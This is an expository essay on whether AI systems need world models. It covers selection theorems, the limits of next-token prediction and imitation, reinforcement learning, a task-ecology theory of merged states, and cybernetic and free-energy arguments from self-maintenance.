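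In pretraining, however, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the next word is "heads" 51 per cent of the time and "tails" otherwise. A model that gives "heads" a probability of 0.51 has an average loss of 0.693, while one that gives it 0.99 has an average loss of 2.262, although both would guess "heads" and be right equally often. The average loss is lowest only when the model gives the true probabilities. By Pinsker's inequality, if a model's average loss after a given piece of text is within 0.02 of the minimum, its probability for any next token is off by at most 0.1.

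A well-trained base model therefore outputs estimates of the transition probabilities of text, with limited error. The state is the text so far, and the next state is that text plus one token. The theorem reaches the same conclusion for agents that succeed at deep goals, but the base model produces these estimates without meeting that premise. This doesn't contradict the result about myopic agents, because that result concerns what an observer can infer from an agent's choice of action, while the base model outputs the estimates themselves.

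How people run the model affects what an observer can learn from its output. If they set it to always return its most likely token, the output shows only the best guess, although the model still computes the probabilities. If they let it sample, an observer can estimate the probabilities by running it repeatedly on the same text. With a thousand samples, the standard error of each estimate is at most 0.016.

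Accuracy at each token also doesn't guarantee accuracy over a long passage. An excess loss of 0.02 per token adds up to 2 over 100 tokens. Pinsker's inequality then limits the error in the probability of a whole continuation only to 1, which rules nothing out because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The low loss is an average over the training text, so the model may be badly wrong in situations that are rare in that text. An agent that acts on its own predictions can easily get into such situations.

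### Text and the world it describes

The transition probabilities of text may differ greatly from those of the world it describes. The button in the earlier example opens a door on 30 per cent of presses. If people write about 80 per cent of the openings but only 20 per cent of the failures, the door will open in 63 per cent of the written accounts. A perfect predictor of those accounts will then give the door a 0.63 probability of opening, although the actual probability is 0.3.

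A complete record can also mislead if the people in it knew something they didn't write down. Suppose pressing the button opens the door 90 per cent of the time when a lamp is lit and 10 per cent of the time when it isn't, and the lamp is lit a quarter of the time. People who can see the lamp press only when it is lit, so their records show the door opening 90 per cent of the time. A model that learns from these records and presses without seeing the lamp will succeed only 30 per cent of the time. The records contain no cases of someone pressing regardless of the lamp, so the model can't learn from them how often its own presses will work.

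Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, makes a related objection in The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025). A list of moves in the board game Othello determines the position of every piece, so a network that predicts moves has enough information to reconstruct the board. The state of a kitchen can't be fully reconstructed from a written description. Spiegel also argues that next-token prediction retains only information that helps predict tokens. A person knows that "the fridge is in the apple" is wrong because fridges are bigger than apples. A model could learn that "the apple" may come before "is in the fridge" but that the reverse order doesn't occur. With enough text, it could learn a vast number of such rules without any idea of size. Spiegel conjectures that language models work this way. The argument shows that they could, but a model that knew sizes could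 also predict text well, and it would need to store far fewer rules.

Predicting text is closer to predicting the world when the environment itself consists of text. A computer terminal receives commands and returns output as text, so a model that accurately predicts complete terminal logs is predicting what the terminal will do. The model may still lack information the user had, such as what was on the disk. But the log records the terminal's responses directly, without relying on anyone's description, and it includes the boring failures. Sutton's distinction between what people say and what happens therefore applies much less to such logs than to stories or forum posts.

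Patel thinks part of this disagreement is about words. In the follow-up, he accepts that pretraining doesn't specifically teach models how their actions will affect the world. But models can explain biology and history flexibly and coherently, and he argues that refusing to call this a world model defines the term by how a system was built instead of by what it can do. Sutton uses a narrower definition. In a July 2026 speech reported in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* (胡, 2026), he reserved the word "model" for a transition model, which should predict, for example, whether taking a certain job would make one happy. The selection theorems also define a world model by what follows each action, so coherent explanations are not enough to show that a system has one.

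### How well an imitator does at goals

An imitator may fall well short of the best possible agent even if it predicts people perfectly. Suppose the people who wrote the training text reach some goal 40 per cent of the time, and the best agent would reach it 80 per cent of the time. A model that chooses exactly as those people do will also succeed 40 per cent of the time, so its δ, the failure rate relative to the best agent, is 0.5. Further pretraining can't lower δ, because a model that chose better than the writers would predict them less accurately.

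The theorem can still apply to an agent this far from the best. If an agent makes the same choice every time and keeps δ at 0.5 on every relevant goal, the error in a transition probability of 0.5 is at most 0.1 at a depth of 101, and at most 0.032 at a depth of 1001. But δ is unlikely to stay at 0.5 as goals get longer. If the imitator's small slips make it 99 per cent as likely as the best agent to complete each sub-goal, its chance of success at a depth of 101 is 36 per cent of the best agent's, and the error bound is 0.117. At a depth of 1001, its chance is less than one twenty-thousandth of the best agent's, and the bound is above 1, so it gives no information. For this imitator, the bound is tightest at a depth of about 100 and loosens after that. Ever greater accuracy at greater depths depends on a steady failure rate, which copying people's mistakes makes harder to maintain.

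Another difficulty is that people disagree, so a perfect imitator of many people must choose at random. Cifuentes's version of the theorem allows random choice, but it requires δ to be below one half, which excludes the imitator with a 40 per cent success rate.

An imitator that always takes the most common choice can do better than the people it learned from. If 60 per cent of them pick the better of two options, the model picks it every time and its regret on that decision is zero, but if 60 per cent pick the worse one, the model is always wrong. A prompt can also lead the model to imitate more skilful people, for example by naming two grandmasters at the top of a chess record. This helps only if the training text includes people who did well, or if the model can work out what a better player would do.

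Predicting text accurately can require a model to give a wrong answer. Most web pages that offer a proof of a famous unsolved conjecture contain a mistake, so an accurate predictor should continue such a page with a flawed proof, even if its weights hold enough information for a correct one. Because much of what people write is true, a model's output becomes more truthful for a long time as its predictions improve. Eventually, further improvement means reproducing people's errors more faithfully. Instruction tuning trains the model to imitate someone who answers questions helpfully instead of someone on the internet, but the people who wrote the example answers didn't have a correct proof either.

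Defenders of pretraining reply that predicting what people write can take more skill than writing it, so human ability doesn't limit what pretraining can reward. Someone can easily multiply two large primes and publish the product followed by the primes. A model that reads the product first must factor it to predict the primes, which is much harder. Similarly, a scientist reads an experiment's result off an instrument, while a model that has read only the description of the method must work the result out.

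The reply is sound, but rewarding a skill doesn't ensure that the model acquires it. A model that can't factor the number has a somewhat higher loss on that page. Being good at prediction also doesn't automatically make a model good at achieving goals. A model may need to understand a disease better than a doctor does to predict the doctor's mistaken diagnosis, but it will still write down the mistaken diagnosis. It would need further training to use what it knows when choosing what to do.

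### What changes with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement-learning post-training supplies much of what Sutton finds missing. The reward defines success, so there is a right thing to do. The model's actions affect what happens next, and each episode spans many tokens. In the interview, Patel pointed to models that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton conceded that a mathematics problem does give a model the goal of finding the proof. But he thought mathematics was a special case because the consequences of each step follow from known rules, as in ordinary planning, whereas an agent in the physical world has to learn what its actions will do.

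Training on software tasks weakens this distinction. A coding model in an unfamiliar repository can't work out the effect of a change from the rules of the programming language alone, because the effect also depends on installed packages, configuration files and other people's code. It has to run the program to find out. A software environment is still far simpler than the physical world, but the model has a goal and learns what its actions do.

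Patel also argues that imitation makes this later training possible. A model that starts from random weights would almost never solve an Olympiad problem, so it would have no successes to learn from. Pretraining makes some successes likely enough for reinforcement learning to build on. Patel uses AlphaGo to show that starting with human data doesn't have to prevent superhuman play, since the program began with human Go games and became better than any human player. AlphaZero became stronger still without human games, so Patel accepts that human data may eventually be unnecessary. Sutton objected in the interview that researchers could always have begun with human knowledge and then moved on to methods that scale, but historically they became attached to the human knowledge and lost to researchers who relied on learning.

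Some of Sutton's criticisms still apply when reinforcement learning is added. One is that a reward conveys little information. Patel estimates about one bit per episode, and an episode may run to tens of thousands of tokens. One bit is the most a success-or-failure reward can convey, and if the model succeeds only 1 per cent of the time, the average is 0.08 bits. The agent Sutton proposes learns its transition model from everything it observes, and the reward is only a small part of that. Patel suggests that the nearest equivalent for a language model would be to train it on every token it observes, but reports hearing from researchers that the simplest way of doing this works poorly. An agent that learned only from rewards could still satisfy the theorems, but it might need a great many episodes to do so.

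Another surviving criticism is that people choose the tasks. *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (The Tech, 2026) reports on a lecture at MIT in which Sutton described a baby moving from one toy to the next and setting itself small problems, such as making a sound happen again. His proposed architecture, OaK (short for "options and knowledge"), would have an agent invent its own sub-problems in the same way, learn a skill for solving each, and add each skill's effects to its transition model. Who chose a goal makes no difference to the theorems, but it matters in practice because an agent that sets its own problems could practise on parts of its environment for which nobody wrote a task.

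### Fixed weights

In 2025 Sutton called training without a goal "starting in the wrong place", but his position had shifted somewhat by July 2026, when he left John Carmack's company Keen to start Oak Lab (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), his co-founder Javed said that any amount of pretraining was acceptable, as was post-training, and that the big disagreement was about what happens afterwards, when the model stops learning. Sutton agreed that prior knowledge and new learning need not conflict. He told 金 (2026), in *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, that the past eight years' focus on human data had disappointed him, but that the arrival of agents was a turning point back towards learning from experience.

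He still thinks language models cover only a fifth or a quarter of intelligence. He told Sequoia Capital that the field had no examples of a system that learns a model and then plans with it, though he allowed that there might be an occasional exception. Several systems do this, including DeepMind's MuZero, which learned models of Atari games and planned with them, and the agents in the experiment by Richens and colleagues, which did so in a much smaller environment. Javed's narrower claim, that no system does this with abstractions it has discovered for itself, is easier to defend.

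Having fixed weights doesn't by itself exclude language models from the theorems. An agent in the theorem about many goals may base each action on its entire history, so it can respond to what it has seen without changing its weights. A language model does this with the text in its context window, the limited amount it can take in at once. Patel thinks this already resembles human learning on the job, and suggests that a model might one day decide for itself when to train on what it has seen. Javed replies that a model using its context is only applying what it has already learned about how to respond to new information. As an example of deeper change, Javed describes people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and at first can't walk, but learn to walk again over two or three years by watching their feet.

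Sutton and Javed want such learning because of what they call the big world hypothesis. It holds that the world is far more complex than any agent, not least because it contains other agents just as complex. No training can therefore prepare a system for every situation, and an agent must keep adjusting its approximations to suit the part of the world it is in. Richens and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their theorem. They write that when an environment's dynamics can't feasibly be learned in advance, success on long goals isn't guaranteed. An agent will then need to do some learning during use, and how fast it can interact with the environment will limit how fast it learns.

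The way developers now train models is consistent with this. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build training environments to teach language models to use a web browser or write financial models in Excel. Patel argues that this effort would make little sense if models were close to learning as people do. Some systems do update their weights after release. Javed gives the example of the code editor Cursor, which updates its shared autocomplete model with data from many users. But this averages over everyone's work, and a single user can't teach the model how their own company operates.

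Updating the weights from one user's experience runs into catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new damages what the network had already learned. Sutton says the problem can be solved. He proposes a separate learning rate for each weight, so that most weights barely change, and a steady supply of new, randomly initialized units. Javed adds that developers would have to train a new language model from scratch to use these methods, because the methods also learn how to learn. At MIT, Sutton said that reliable continual learning didn't yet exist, and that this was the main reason he couldn't show OaK working on a large scale.

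## The case that models learn only what their training tasks test

Nayebi points out that no selection theorem can show that an agent must tell apart states its goals never test. This leaves room for a position between the view that training already covers many goals and the view that predicting text gives a model no goals at all. On this position, training selects for a world model that needs to contain only the distinctions the training tasks reward. A language model could then succeed at many goals it never practised, as long as they depend on those distinctions, and fail at a simple goal that depends on a different one.

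A 2026 theory of task ecologies makes this position precise for next-token prediction. A task ecology is the distribution of tasks or contexts on which a system is trained or selected.

### What merging two states costs

The theory assumes a finite set of world states, each with some probability. For example, the world might have two equally likely states. In one, the coin used in a game lands heads 90 per cent of the time, and in the other it lands tails 90 per cent of the time. The text gives some evidence of which coin is in use, such as its maker's name, and sometimes reaches the words "the coin landed". Every context counts as a task of predicting the next token given the state of the world.

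An encoding gives each state a code. If two states share a code, the encoding merges them, and the model makes the same predictions in both. The theory asks how low the average loss can go for a predictor that sees only the code and the context. The answer has two parts:

lowest loss = H(next token | context, state) + Σₓ πₓ · average over contexts of JSₓ.

The first part is the uncertainty that remains even when a predictor is given the state. The second is a penalty for merging different states into one code. For each code x, πₓ is the probability that the world is in one of the states with that code. JSₓ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between those states' next-token distributions, which measures how much a predictor would improve, on average, if it were given the actual state.

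A predictor that tracks which coin is in use has an average loss of 0.469 bits per toss. One that has merged the two coins can do no better than give heads and tails equal odds, for a loss of 1 bit. Merging therefore adds 0.531 bits of loss wherever the difference between the coins affects the prediction. If that happens in only one context in a thousand, and the two states predict the same tokens everywhere else, merging adds about 0.0005 bits per token on average.

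The Jensen–Shannon divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the distributions are identical. The penalty is therefore zero if the states in each merged group give the same predictions in every context that has a positive probability in training, and otherwise the loss is higher than it could have been.

The model can also keep such states apart without predicting any worse, so perfect prediction doesn't force it to discard anything. But the simplest encoding that predicts perfectly merges every pair of states that training never tells apart. Suppose the game is played on one of two tables, which are equally likely and never affect the text. Coin and table together make four states, which take two bits to record, but one bit is enough to predict the text perfectly.

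A larger network and a broader corpus therefore help in different ways. A larger network may be able to represent more distinctions, but it doesn't change which ones training rewards. Adding new kinds of text can increase the number of rewarded distinctions, and it won't completely remove any as long as the old text stays in the mixture. If two states would produce the same text in every possible context, a model can't learn to tell them apart from text alone and would need images or some other kind of data.

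### When a rare distinction survives

A penalty of 0.0005 bits per token gives a network little reason to keep the coins apart. To model a preference for simplicity, the theory adds a charge of β for each bit of complexity in the encoding. Splitting a group of states in two then pays off only if

average JS > β · h(λ),

where λ is the share of the group's probability that goes to one side of the split, and h(λ) = −λ log λ − (1−λ) log(1−λ) is the added complexity. For two equally likely coins, h is 1 bit. If every context reveals the difference, the distinction survives any β below 0.531. If one context in a thousand reveals it, a β of 0.001 is enough to erase it.

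The distinction between two states survives over a much wider range of β when one state is rare than when the difference between them rarely shows. If one of the coins is in use only 1 per cent of the time but every context reveals it, the gain from the distinction falls to 0.025 bits and the added complexity falls to 0.081 bits, so the distinction survives at any β below 0.31. If the coins are equally common but only 1 per cent of contexts reveal the difference, it survives only when β is below 0.0053.

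The theory assumes the penalty for complexity rather than deriving it from how developers train networks. Over a billion tokens, a saving of 0.0005 bits per token adds up to about half a million bits, far more than it takes to record which maker's coins favour heads. Whether training erases such a distinction depends on the limits of the network and the training process.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found a threshold of this kind in training runs reported in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on web text mixed with invented biographies, each giving a person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. With 320,000 biographies, a 70-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing when the biographies made up a quarter of the data or less, and it improved steadily only once their share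 passed 30 per cent. Longer training barely helped, and at a share of 20 per cent the model still recalled almost nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times.

Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. A small network lowers its total loss most by using its capacity for the web text, until the biographies become frequent enough to be worth storing. Larger networks have capacity left over for rarer facts. When the frequency of the biographies was varied, the lowest frequency at which a model learned a fact fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of 1.15, so a model ten times larger could learn facts about 14 times rarer. They found a similar pattern in three families of open models, using Wikipedia page views to estimate how often a fact appears in training text. A small model may therefore fail to learn a distinction that shows in one context in a thousand, even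 if a large model learns it easily.

Facts about invented people follow no rule, so the network has to store each one separately. A rule that covers many cases should take less capacity, because the network can store it once. But Gu and colleagues saw a similar sudden transition when they varied the frequency of worked examples of finding the slope between two points, so procedures can also fall below the threshold.

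Broader training data can then reduce how much a model learns. In another experiment, real Wikipedia biographies made up 10 per cent of the data. Discarding half of the biographies while keeping their share at 10 per cent quadrupled the number of facts a 410-million-parameter model learned, because each remaining biography appeared more often. If training tasks behave in the same way, spreading a fixed amount of training over more of them could leave some too rare for the model to learn anything from them.

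### What a prompt can add

The theory requires a model to use the same encoding for every task. A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all language models, meets this condition once its weights are frozen, since tasks then differ only in the text it receives. A mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, also meets it, because the text alone determines which parts are used. A model with separately fine-tuned weights for each task does not, since it could encode two states identically for one task and differently for another.

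The theory implies that when a model's weights are frozen, in-context learning, where the model picks up a task from instructions or examples in its prompt, doesn't let it tell more states apart. If it makes the same predictions in two states under every possible prompt, no prompt will separate them. Step-by-step reasoning can make a distinction easier to use, but it can't add one that the weights don't support.

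This result is close to true by definition, and it restricts prompting less than it might seem to, because it compares the same prompt in both states. If a user pastes in the results of the last twenty tosses, the text differs depending on the coin, and a model that can count can then predict the next toss well. A prompt can also explain which maker's coins favour heads. If the model can apply the explanation, some prompt separates the two states, even if no training text did. The result therefore leaves open how much a model can learn from its context about an environment it was not trained on.

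### Outside the training ecology

Suppose merging the two coins raises a model's average training loss by 0.0005 bits per token, and a casino then uses the model only to predict tosses. Its loss is then 0.531 bits per toss above the best possible, about a thousand times the average increase in training. Next-token loss weights a distinction by how often it matters in the training text, which may have little to do with how much it matters to a user's goal. Whether a command deletes the backup or the original affects very few tokens on the internet, but it can determine whether a task succeeds.

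If training never tested the difference, two models with the same perfect training loss could give opposite odds for the first toss they were asked about. The theory therefore predicts that models trained on similar text will agree about distinctions the text tests strongly and disagree about those it tests weakly or not at all. It also predicts that errors will be most common on the weakly tested distinctions.

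The theory's author looked for this pattern with microgpt, a very small language model that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in February 2026. Models trained on English, French and German had a higher loss on Italian and Finnish than on those three languages, and a still higher loss on the Voynich manuscript, which is written in an undeciphered script. The models also disagreed with one another more on Italian and Finnish, and most on the manuscript. These results fit the theory, but almost any account of learning would predict worse performance on unfamiliar languages, so they are weak evidence about merging in particular.

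More specific evidence comes from Othello. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict moves and then trained them further to reconstruct the board. Even when a reconstruction was wrong, it often had the same legal next moves as the real board. Vafa and colleagues write that the networks often recovered enough of the board to work out those moves. When trained on other new tasks, the networks also tended to treat different positions alike if they had the same legal next moves. Such positions can allow different moves later in the game, so a perfect predictor would need to distinguish them.

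### How post-training can restore a distinction

Some properties that users care about, such as whether a proof is correct, affect next-token prediction only slightly. A proof with one wrong sign reads much like a correct one, and most of its tokens are equally predictable. Post-training can test such properties directly.

The theory represents post-training as a mixture in which a share α of the tasks comes from a new ecology. The value of a distinction is then a weighted average of its value in the old tasks and in the new ones. Suppose a distinction must be worth 0.01 bits to survive. The coins are worth 0.00053 bits in pretraining, and post-training asks about nothing but tosses, where they are worth 0.531. The distinction comes back once

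(1−α) · 0.00053 + α · 0.531 > 0.01,

which requires α to be above about 1.8 per cent. If only a tenth of the new tasks reveal the difference, α must be above about 18 per cent.

In principle, adding tasks can add rewarded distinctions but not remove them, because any distinction that had some value before still has some. With a fixed penalty for complexity, though, post-training can also erase distinctions. A distinction worth 0.011 bits in pretraining and nothing in post-training falls below the threshold of 0.01 bits once α exceeds 9 per cent. In practice, developers usually post-train a model after pretraining instead of mixing the two, which may put old distinctions at greater risk than the formula implies.

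Two experiments with microgpt tested this account on code in the programming language Lisp, where every opening bracket needs a matching closing one. In the first, the author trained models on code with balanced and unbalanced brackets, and varied the share of training pieces that ended with a label saying which kind they were. The models' loss in predicting the label fell from 25.6 when no training piece had a label to 0.19 when all of them did. The loss of 25.6 mostly reflects that the models had never seen a label. But guessing evenly between the two labels would give a loss of 1 in bits, or 0.69 in natural-logarithm units, so a loss of 0.19 shows that the models trained only on labeled pieces could usually tell balanced code from unbalanced.

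In the second experiment, which used no labels, the author varied the share of training code that kept its brackets and removed the brackets from the rest. The author then measured how much better the models predicted real code than the same code with its brackets shuffled.

| Share of training code with brackets | Advantage for real code |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 |
| 1.0 | 0.78 |

So a tenth of the brackets produced more than half of the full effect, even though no training example was labelled as balanced or unbalanced. Shuffling also puts brackets in places where they rarely occur, such as a closing bracket just before a word that normally follows an opening one. A model could detect this without tracking how the brackets nest. The models in the first row had never seen a bracket, so their failure shows the effect of leaving brackets out of training altogether, which is a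 simpler case than losing a rare distinction to simplicity pressure.

The author also simulated a population of training recipes in which those that did better on the test were more likely to be copied. Over 25 generations, the average share of code with brackets rose from 0.47 to 0.89. Developers who keep and build on the models that do best on benchmarks could similarly favour training data that preserves a distinction, even when keeping it does little to reduce next-token loss.

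### From ideal predictors to trained networks

The theory's main results describe the best possible predictor for a given encoding. A real network may preserve a distinction and still use it badly, and the theory does not limit how far the network can fall short of that predictor. The theorems also do not cover the course of training, which may stop well short of the lowest possible loss.

A further theorem gives an amount of data sufficient to ensure that the best-fitting encoding keeps every rewarded distinction. It assumes the model finds the encoding with the lowest loss on its training data and never gives an actual token a probability below a fixed minimum. In the two-coin world, if that minimum is 0.1, about 340 examples are enough for 95 per cent confidence when every context reveals the coin. When only one context in a thousand reveals it, the figure is about 340 million, because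 it grows with the square of the rarity. The bound is deliberately cautious, so less data may be enough.

These results largely do not cover reinforcement-learning post-training. The exact split into unavoidable uncertainty and a merging penalty applies to next-token loss. The theory can describe other kinds of task in the same terms, but it includes no proof of an equivalent result for a reward that depends on whether a long sequence of actions succeeded.

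The experiments can't fill this gap, because they used very small models whose training conditions the author could control completely. Nobody can list every context in a frontier model's training text, so researchers can only use the model's answers to a limited set of prompts to estimate which states it has merged.

### How much one goal teaches

*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) calculates how much of an agent's environment a single goal tests in an idealized case. The environment has n states and m actions, and an observer initially treats every possible set of transition probabilities as equally likely. The observer then learns which policy earns the most reward. If the reward depends only on the state and varies between states, this tells the observer exactly n log₂ m bits about the environment.

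The proof relies on a symmetry between policies. With m actions available in each of n states, there are mⁿ policies that choose one action for each state. Swapping the effects of two policies' actions in every state where they differ turns an environment where the first policy is best into one where the second is best. Every policy is therefore best in an equal share of possible environments, and ties are so rare that they don't affect the calculation. Learning which policy is best narrows the possible environments to one of mⁿ equal shares, which provides n log₂ m bits of information about the environment.

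With 20 states and 5 actions, the best policy carries 46.4 bits, or about 0.024 bits for each of the environment's 1,900 independent transition probabilities. Using k different rewards gives at most k times as much information, and less if their best policies overlap, so an average of one bit per probability would take at least 41 rewards. The theorem about many goals, by contrast, recovers every transition probability to within a known error, but it requires competence at a large family of goals designed for that purpose.

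The result holds regardless of how detailed the reward is or how long the time horizon is. Rewarding a single state yields as much information as giving every state a different reward. The amount of information is also the same whether the agent maximizes its long-run average reward or its total reward over a fixed number of steps. This is true even for a single step, provided the agent might start in any state. The single-step result is consistent with the theorem about myopic agents, because knowing that one action is better than another can rule out many environments without fixing any particular transition probability.

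The calculation assumes that the agent is exactly optimal, sees the full state, has no memory and never chooses at random. Harwood and colleagues leave suboptimal agents to future work. The result also depends on the observer's initial ignorance. The observer's starting probabilities need not be equal, but swapping the names of the actions must leave them unchanged. Someone who already knows what a "delete" command does will learn less from watching an agent use it.

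A language model can't come close to meeting these assumptions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, about 10⁴⁷ ten-token texts are possible. If each were a separate state with unrelated transition probabilities, an optimal policy would carry more than 10⁴⁸ bits. A network with a trillion 16-bit weights can store only about 10¹³ bits. A language model can therefore do well only where one rule covers a great many states. Far fewer policies could then be optimal, so the optimal policy carries far less information.

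## The case that world models come from having to stay alive

Developers decide which distinctions a language model's training rewards, while the distinctions that matter for an animal are those that affect whether it lives. Some cyberneticians, neuroscientists and philosophers think this is why animals know so much about their surroundings. An organism must keep its temperature, energy and much else within narrow limits while the world around it changes. They argue that it can't do this for long unless it tracks what is happening and anticipates what will happen next. Systems that fail to maintain themselves cease to exist, and this form of selection, called survival pressure, would then produce world models in anything that lasts. Several add that an organism learns what is worth knowing because some outcomes are good or bad for it, which they say is not true of a language model.

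### What the good regulator theorem proves

An early mathematical argument for this view came from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of what it regulates. They applied this to the brain, which regulates the conditions for its owner's survival, and concluded that it must model its environment. *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* notes that cognitive scientists have since cited the theorem to support internal models with more than intuition.

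In the theorem, a regulator sees the state of a system, S, and makes a response, R. The two together determine an outcome, Z. For example, S could be the weather, R the setting of a heater and Z the temperature indoors. Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when the outcome varies as little as possible. They measure this variation by the outcome's entropy, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), which is zero if the outcome is always the same.

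Suppose three kinds of weather are equally likely, and in two of them the room ends up at 20 degrees. In the third, the regulator tosses a coin to choose between a response that leads to 20 degrees and one that leads to 25. The room is then at 20 degrees five times in six, and the entropy of the outcome is 0.65 bits. If the regulator always picked the response that leads to 20, the entropy would be zero. An optimal regulator therefore never mixes responses that lead to different outcomes in the same state. It may still choose at random between responses that lead to the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby regard this as needless complexity. The simplest optimal regulator makes exactly one response to each state, so R is a function of S, and the theorem means only this by "model".

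If shutting a cellar's door holds it at 12 degrees in any weather, a regulator that always shuts the door is optimal and as simple as possible. Its behaviour carries no information about the weather, yet it satisfies the theorem because a constant function is still a function. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* makes this point and concludes that the result is about entropy and has little to do with models. It also repeats Daniel Scholten's example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350 degrees Fahrenheit. The thermostat counts as an excellent regulator because it keeps entropy low, even though the heat would kill anyone in the room.

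John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* points out another problem, which is that the proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly. The regulator never has to infer hidden facts from partial evidence, which is what people usually build models for, and one that merely copied the state would count as a model of it. Wentworth's repaired theorem does require a real model, but only when the regulator must prepare for many possible decisions, so the need for a model comes from that variety rather than from having to survive.

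### Regulating oneself

Researchers in artificial life have built many agents that perform tasks with no apparent model. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a version of the theorem that applies to such agents. It covers agents that see only part of their environment and systems that regulate themselves, as an animal regulates its body temperature. An observer first chooses a set of good states for the agent and its environment together. The agent is a good regulator if, from at least some starting points, the pair stays within that set forever. Virgo and colleagues show that the observer can then always interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently when new evidence arrives.

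Suppose a marmot hides when it hears an alarm call and feeds otherwise, and the call sounds exactly when a hawk is near. The marmot is in danger only if it feeds while a hawk is near. An observer can say that the feeding marmot believes there is no hawk, and that the hiding marmot believes there is one. But a marmot that starts out hiding with no hawk near is also safe. If the observer includes that case, the hiding marmot has no belief about whether a hawk is near. Both interpretations are consistent, and the marmot's behaviour gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

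The theorem also applies to a doorstop. A doorstop holds a door open just by being there, so an observer can interpret it as always believing that the door is in a state where the doorstop works. Virgo and colleagues accept this and call such a model trivial. A detective is at the other extreme, with beliefs that change with every clue and witness. They think the difference is how intertwined an agent is with its environment, but they don't yet have a way to measure this. Self-maintenance alone therefore guarantees only that someone could describe the system as having a model, which may be as trivial as the doorstop's.

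### Persisting as if by prediction

The neuroscientist Karl Friston starts from persistence itself. Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, considers systems with a Markov blanket, a boundary through which all influence between inside and outside must pass. In a cell, the membrane plays this role. A system that persists keeps returning to a limited range of states, so it seldom has sensations that are unusual for a system of its kind. The surprise of a sensation s is −ln p(s), where p(s) is how probable it is for such a system. Free energy adds a second term:

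F = −ln p(s) + D.

The internal states stand for a belief about the outside world, and D measures how far this belief is from the one Bayes' rule would give after the sensation. D is never negative, so free energy is never less than surprise.

For example, a lizard might spend 80 per cent of its time in the sun. Its skin feels warm 90 per cent of the time in the sun and 10 per cent in the shade, so it feels cold 26 per cent of the time overall. When it feels cold, the surprise is 1.35. If its internal state still represents an 80 per cent chance of sun, D is 0.52 and free energy is 1.86. Bayes' rule puts the chance of sun at 31 per cent. Once the internal state matches that, free energy falls to 1.35, and the lizard can reduce it further only by acting. If it moves until it feels warm and updates its belief again, free energy falls to 0.30. Perception and action thus both lower free energy,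 which statisticians also minimize in approximate Bayesian inference.

Friston concludes that persisting systems of this kind "will appear to model" their world and act on it in ways that preserve them. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) explains that biologists usually ask what things must do in order to exist, while the principle starts from the fact that things exist and is used to work out what they must do. The review also calls the principle almost tautological and compares it to the principle of least action in physics, which doesn't tell anyone how to throw a ball. Only a specific model of a specific system gives predictions that could turn out false.

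The standard objection is that a system can appear to perform inference without having a model that it uses. A Watt governor is a pair of spinning weights that rise as a steam engine speeds up and partly close its valve. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) grants that an observer can describe the governor as performing inference. But the governor is at most a model of the engine to the observer, and it has no model of its own to use. Having one could explain abilities such as imagining what would have happened otherwise. As a practical test, the commentary suggests that researchers may credit a system with a model if doing so leads to new predictions they can check.

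Not all defenders of the principle claim that organisms store a model. According to *A tale of two densities*, the generative model exists only in the organism's activity, which enacts it. This answers the objection by giving up the claim that matters for the selection theorems, which concern information about what follows each action. The angle of a governor's weights indicates the engine's current speed, but not how the engine would respond to a different valve setting. The free-energy description fits both the governor and a mouse, so it can't by itself explain why the mouse knows so much more.

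### Needs, bodies and meaning

Enactivism, a school of cognitive science, holds that meaning arises from an organism's need to maintain itself as a physical, metabolizing system. The philosopher Ezequiel Di Paolo helped develop the idea that life is precarious, in that an organism falls apart unless it keeps acting. *Multiscale integration* cites Di Paolo for the example of a cell, which must constantly maintain its boundary or dissipate into its surroundings. On this view, sugar matters to a bacterium in a way that it doesn't matter to a chemical sensor. Virgo and colleagues cite Di Paolo's work from 2005 and 2007 for the link between meaning and self-maintenance. That work concerns organisms and predates large language models. Extended to language models, the argument would be that they aren't precarious, because a model's weights remain on disk whether its answers are good or bad.

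*The Problem of Meaning* similarly claims that the information computers process means something to their users but nothing to the computers themselves. The paper proposes that an artificial agent could have a norm of its own if it acted to minimize the free energy it expected in the future. It also considers the objection that such an agent would only simulate autonomy, and that real autonomy requires a material body.

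Pezzulo, Parr, Cisek, Clark and Friston apply similar reasoning to language models in *Generating Meaning* (2024), a paper on what they call passive AI. They are theorists of active inference, an account of perception and action built on the free-energy principle. According to the summary of their argument in *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023), both organisms and generative AI rely on models that predict their inputs, but organisms learn theirs through purposeful interaction with the world. On this account, sensorimotor experience gives organisms a core understanding and "a sense of mattering" on which later knowledge builds, and language models lack both of these foundations.

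Three of the five, Pezzulo, Parr and Friston, later gave a longer list in *Shared worlds, shared minds* (2025). They write that current generative models learn almost entirely passively, without intrinsic goals or agency. The models can't choose what to read, attend to or ignore, can't direct their own learning, and have no intentions. Organisms also sense the internal state of their bodies and learn from this what matters to them. What is good or bad for the organism is part of its model from the start.

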